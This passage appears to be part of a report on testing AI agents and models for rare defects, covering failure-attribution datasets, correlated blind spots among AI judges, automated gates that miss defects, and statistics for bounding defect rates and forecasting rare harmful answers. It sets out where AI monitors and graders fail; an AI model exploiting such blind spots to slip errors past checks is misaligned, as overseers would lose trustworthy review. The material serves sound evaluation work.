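DeFA identifies the exact step almost three times as often as the single prompt, but it gets within three steps only slightly more often. Its advantage would therefore be small for a person who reads the surrounding steps anyway, and larger for software that repairs runs automatically.

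*Who&When Pro* describes a newer dataset that gets its labels by creating the errors. Each of its 12,326 failed runs exactly replays the start of a successful run, then injects an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the designers kept only errors that turned success into failure, so they know which step caused the failure. On 300 of these runs, DeFA named the exact step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the single prompt.

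Injected errors can be easier to recognise than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time. It found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of the runs from two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error. Judges trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in reasoning for the later steps. Untrained judges such as Claude Sonnet 5 scored under 60% and lost at most nine points.

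On another dataset, a similar classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Some of this gap may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were injected. Still, a buyer should ask for results on failures that agents produced themselves. *VERSE* (2026) includes such a test, on 208 failed coding runs in which people had marked the faulty steps. The tool's first choice was a marked step 22.6% of the time.

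### When several corrections could have saved the run

Deng and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The label therefore depends on a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The agent that merged two customers with the same name at step 12 could have avoided the failure by looking up their dates of birth at step 5, by declining to merge them at step 12, or by noticing the error at step 15 and separating them before it sent the bill. The decisive step is step 5 if skipping the lookup counts as a mistake and step 12 if it doesn't. Either way, nobody knows whether the corrected run would have succeeded until they run it, because the agent might have made another mistake later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the decisive step from the *origin*, the earliest point at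 which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure.

Experts often disagree about which steps to blame. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. A long run took each expert about 31 minutes. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. The paper attributes the disagreement to different views of how the agents should have worked, such as whether to search the web before writing code. Some of it is probably oversight, since human reviewers also miss defects.

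People can disagree even about the type of failure. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge on 40 runs. Agreement (kappa) was 0.61 between people and 0.84 between people and the judge.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action after which the goal was out of reach. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped. On three sets of runs with many such failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method they tested. The share of failures with a decisive step varied widely, reaching 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecoms tasks. A benchmark that doesn't report this share could give a high score to a tool that always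 names the last step without reading the run.

### Shared blind spots

The main objection to AI judges is that a judge similar to the model that wrote the output may make the same mistakes. If a model misreads the termination clause while writing the deal memo, a second session of that model may misread it too and confirm the wrong date.

Switching to another company's model only partly solves the problem. Song cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds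 of AI judge.

In one round of Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 missed 57% of the 150 planted errors, but 69% of those that Claude missed. Together they missed 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected if their misses were independent. The pair still found 85 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. Some of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair.

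The experiment also tests Claude's review of its own work under favourable conditions. Claude planted the errors and recorded the right answers, so they were mistakes it could recognise. A model that has misunderstood a clause is less likely to notice its mistake.

The usual reply is that checking is easier than producing. Writing the deal memo means finding the important clauses in a large set of papers, while checking its end date means comparing one line with one clause. Pandit and colleagues' results partly support this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72, yet its balanced accuracy at telling sound solutions from flawed ones was 78%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 53% at identifying the first error, barely more than it could have scored by approving everything. The reply is therefore stronger for detecting that there is an error than for locating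 it. It is also weak for omissions, because a checker may have to repeat much of the work to find what is missing.

Executable checks avoid the problem if their expected answers come from outside the model. If the AI that misread the contract also writes the test, the test will have 2029 as its correct answer.

### What flags do to a reviewer

Flags draw a reviewer's attention to the marked places and may reduce it elsewhere. An unmarked page can look as if someone has already approved it. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI seemed confident.

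Whether this matters depends on how many defects the tool misses. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of defects, and confirms 90% of those that a tool correctly flags. If the tool flags 40% of defects, roughly GPT-5.4's rate on Song's code, the reviewer finds 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72% of all defects when they read the unmarked pages as carefully as before. If their detection rate on those pages falls to 30%, they find only 54%, fewer than without the tool. The tool helps only if that rate stays above 40%. With a tool that flags 90% of defects, the reviewer finds at least 81% even if they ignore every unmarked page.

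This assumes that the defects a tool misses are no harder for people to find than the ones it catches. If the tool and the reviewer both overlook omissions, the combined result will be worse.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts and concludes that the models may be useful for generating comments under human oversight but are not suitable for screening papers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends letting software rank the steps most likely to be faulty, having a person sign the final verdict, and storing the ranking and the verdict separately. A company that keeps both records can see how often its reviewers overrule the software. It could also plant errors on pages the software did not flag to test whether reviewers still read those pages.

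## How many outputs must be tested to trust a low defect rate

A company that stops reviewing every memo relies on its estimate of how many contain a fatal defect. The rarer the defects, the more memos it must check before it can trust that estimate.

Suppose a share *p* of memos have a fatal defect, and a tester checks *n* memos drawn at random from the system's normal work. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 memos. A company that accepts a system only if all 299 are clean will therefore accept one with a defect rate of 1% or more at most one time in 20, which is what 95% confidence means here. In general, the test needs

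n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

clean outputs. To claim that at least 99.9% of memos are free of fatal defects takes 2,995 clean ones.

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* clean outputs rule out defect rates above roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table gives the exact limits for several sample sizes.

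| Clean outputs | A test of this size | Highest defect rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Deccan AI's consulting benchmark | 4.2% |
| 120 | Harvey's private legal tasks | 2.5% |
| 150 | The first FrontierCode | 2.0% |
| 299 | | 1.0% |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | | 0.1% |

So even a perfect score on Harvey's private tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 40. A system that fails on one output in 1,000 would get a perfect score on a 520-question test 59% of the time, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the security vendor APIsec. Samples this small are also one reason agents' 99% horizons are so poorly known.

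The zero-failure test often rejects good systems. A system with a true defect rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail the 299-memo test 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it could have at most one fatal defect in about 5,800 memos. A company can allow for some bad luck by planning a larger test, which accepts one failure in 473 memos, or two in 628, with the same confidence.

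A developer has to choose the test plan in advance. If the developer restarts the test after every defective memo, a system with a 1% defect rate has about an even chance of producing 299 clean memos in a row within 14 attempts.

Testing alone is not a practical way to establish extremely low defect rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing at most one failure in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. For programs, it suggests proving most cases correct and sampling only the rest. If proofs covered all but one case in 1,000, about three million clean runs on the remaining cases would be enough. This method does not carry over to a deal memo, because nobody can prove most of a memo correct in this way.

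### Repeated runs and unfamiliar tasks

The formula assumes that each output is an independent sample of real use. Running 30 contracts ten times each produces 300 memos, but if the system reads each contract the same way every time, the tester has only 30 separate results. Finding no defects would then rule out only defect rates above 9.5%, rather than those above 1%.

Runs of the same task are usually only partly alike. A common approximation divides the number of outputs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between those runs. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, 300 memos count as about 158 independent ones. Kaur applies the same correction to test questions written from a shared template.

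Published results do not always make clear what the testers counted. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model did worse than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the four cases are prompts, so readers cannot calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

Repeated runs are still useful for identifying risky tasks. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) separates this aim from estimating the average failure rate. If the system misreads a contract 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five runs will show no error, so a few runs would probably miss the problem. To estimate the average rate, a tester who can check 300 memos learns most if each memo covers a different contract.

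The test contracts also have to resemble the ones the company actually handles. If a tenth of the company's work involves a kind of contract missing from the test, the overall defect rate could be almost 11% even after 299 clean memos on the other kinds, because every memo on the missing kind could be wrong.

### Defects the grader misses

Suppose 5% of memos have a fatal defect and the grader detects 80% of them. If the grader never fails a sound memo, the observed defect rate is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. With a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

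observed rate = true rate × d + (1 − true rate) × f,

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (d − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this 1978 correction for AI judges. In the example, dividing 0.04 by 0.8 recovers the true rate of 5%.

False alarms push the observed rate up. If the grader also fails 1% of sound memos, the observed rate in the example is 4.95%, which is close to the true rate only by coincidence. If only 0.5% of memos were defective, the observed rate with the same grader would be 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate.

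A zero-failure test needs more outputs if the grader misses defects. If the grader catches 80% of defects, it takes 373 memos in which the grader finds no defects to rule out a true defect rate of 1%. If the grader catches 40%, close to the rate at which people caught silent defects in AI-written code, it takes 748.

The correction depends on knowing the detection rate, which is hard to measure when defects are rare. If a grader catches 16 of 20 known defects, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. An observed defect rate of 4% could then mean a true rate from 4.2% to 7.1%, before allowing for chance in the test itself. Collecting 20 natural defects at a 5% rate would take about 400 memos. Planting defects is faster, but planted defects may not be typical. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction based on one model's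 outputs can increase the bias when applied to another's, because a judge may detect the two models' errors at different rates.

Dividing the observed defect rate by the grader's detection rate cannot correct for missed defects if the grader flags nothing, because the result is still zero. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software never passed its findings to the gate.

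### Faulty answer keys

Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter most when a system is nearly perfect. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong and a system gets 0.5% of questions wrong, the benchmark will record failures on about 2.5% of questions, and four-fifths of those failures will come from errors in the key. In a zero-failure test, one such error is enough to reject a perfect system.

For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that developers considered largely solved. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In one arithmetic question, the official answer for the number of bags of cookies was 2, although the question stated that there were 14.

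That question came from SVAMP, a set of school problems. The researchers sampled 300 SVAMP questions, removed 27 and corrected the answers to three. This reduced the average number of failures per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so faults in the benchmark had caused 77% of the original failures. Such faults caused more than half of the failures in eight of the 14 benchmarks for which the researchers calculated the share. The share was 48% for GSM8K, another set of school problems, but only 5% for high-school mathematics and 10% for a test of what pronouns refer to.

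Real errors remained after the cleaning, and some followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by six seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake in 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. But a low average error rate can still mislead, because a user who asked only these kinds of questions would have seen the errors often.

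The cleaning method misses any wrong official answer that every model happens to match. Inspecting only the failures can also make a system look better than it is. A tester should decide beforehand what justifies removing a question, and also check a sample of the passes.

### Estimating the defects nobody found

If one reviewer finds 30 defects in a batch of memos, the batch might contain 31 or 300. A second reviewer who works independently makes it possible to estimate the total, using a method called *capture-recapture* that ecologists developed for counting animals. If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects, and *m* of these are the same, then

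estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects and a second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore caught 75% of the second's defects. If the first reviewer caught the same share of all defects, the total is 40. Together the two found 36 different defects, so an estimated four remain undetected.

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that two inspectors' counts can be enough to estimate the defect rate, even if nobody knows which defects they both found. A memo with many defects tends to give both inspectors high counts, and the strength of this correlation can be used to estimate their detection rates. Reaching the same precision takes more items than it would if the shared defects were known.

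Both methods assume that one reviewer is no more likely to find a defect if the other has found it. This assumption fails when some defects are hard for everyone to find. If the batch also contains 20 invented clauses that neither reviewer can recognise, the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60.

Song's experiment with planted errors shows how large this bias can be. Of the 150 errors, Claude found about 56, GPT-5.4 found about 65, and both found about 36 of the same ones. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at roughly 100, which is a third too low. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that let detection rates vary between defects and between reviewers. These versions need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for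 useful estimates at four inspectors. No version can count defects that every reviewer is certain to miss.

A developer may care less about the number of undiscovered defects than about the chance that the next user encounters one. To estimate this chance, divide the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If eight kinds of failure each occurred once in 1,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run fails in a new way is 0.8%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply this estimate to software releases in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. Despite the title, the estimate is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations with 25 observations, it was at or above the true value only 53% of the time.

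In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure. The bound holds with a chosen confidence even if the developer checks it after every run and stops when it is low enough. They tested it on records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, and needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%. With an AI grader and human checks on a random share of its verdicts, they needed only 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions. The result depends on how narrowly the developer defines each kind of failure, since narrower definitions make more failures count as new.

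### Rare defects with large losses

A defect rate counts a misspelt party name and a wrong date with ruinous consequences equally if both fail the acceptance rule. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score includes average severity, but Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. A small test will probably miss the catastrophic failures and so underestimate average severity.

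Testers can reduce this problem by checking more of the high-stakes cases. Suppose a fatal defect loses 100,000 minutes on the largest 5% of contracts and 1,000 minutes on the others. A random sample of 300 memos would include about 15 on large contracts. Even if all 15 were clean, the defect rate on large contracts could be as high as 18%. Testing 150 memos of each kind would lower that limit to 2% if all the large-contract memos were clean.

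If this test finds six defects in the memos on large contracts and three in the others, the raw defect rate is 3%. To get the rate in real use, the tester has to weight each group's rate by its share of the work, which gives 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.1%. The expected loss per memo is 200 minutes from large contracts and 19 from the rest, so large contracts account for 91% of the loss but only about a tenth of the defects.

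Li and colleagues allow the same kind of weighting even if the tester changes the mix of tasks during the test. The tester has to know how much each kind of task was over- or under-sampled, and every kind must keep some chance of being selected.

Li and colleagues point out that even weighted sampling cannot limit the expected loss if a single failure could cost any amount. After 1,000 clean runs, an agent might still fail in 0.3% of cases. If its account limits spending to €1,000 per run, the expected loss from wrong payments is at most about €3 per run.

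### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

A model that gives only safe answers in a test may still have had, say, a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to one of the questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses these chances to forecast failures over many more queries.

The researchers measure the probability *p* that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each query, then convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line predicts the score of the worst query in a much larger set. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, that the tails of many distributions follow this kind of line.

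Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the straight-line rule, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The predicted chance is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more, mostly where the probabilities were tiny.

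A forecast from ten queries is sensitive to which queries the test included. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers adapt. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of uses.

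The idea could also apply to ordinary defects. A tester who knows a contract's end date could record how much probability the model gives to other dates, even when it writes the right one. This would work only for defects the tester thought to measure.

### What a reader needs to redo the calculation

In a preliminary review of nine public documents on AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly the trials depended on one another. The table shows, with invented results, what a useful report on the deal-memo system might contain.

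| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rule | No false date, party or sum of money |
| System | Model version, instructions and software, unchanged during the test |
| Source of the tasks | Random sample of last year's supply contracts, all in English |
| Number of outputs | 400 contracts, one memo each, a number fixed in advance |
| Failures | Two, both confirmed against the contracts, with the likely loss from each |
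| Exclusions | One further contract, because the answer key gave the wrong date |
| Grader | Caught 45 of 50 planted errors |

From these figures, a reader can calculate that two failures in 400 put the rate of detected defects below about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. Dividing by the grader's 90% detection rate to account for missed defects raises the limit to 1.7%. If the reader also counts the excluded contract as a failure, the limit is 2.1%. If the grader catches only 60% of natural errors because they are harder to spot than planted ones, the limit for the original two failures is 2.6%.
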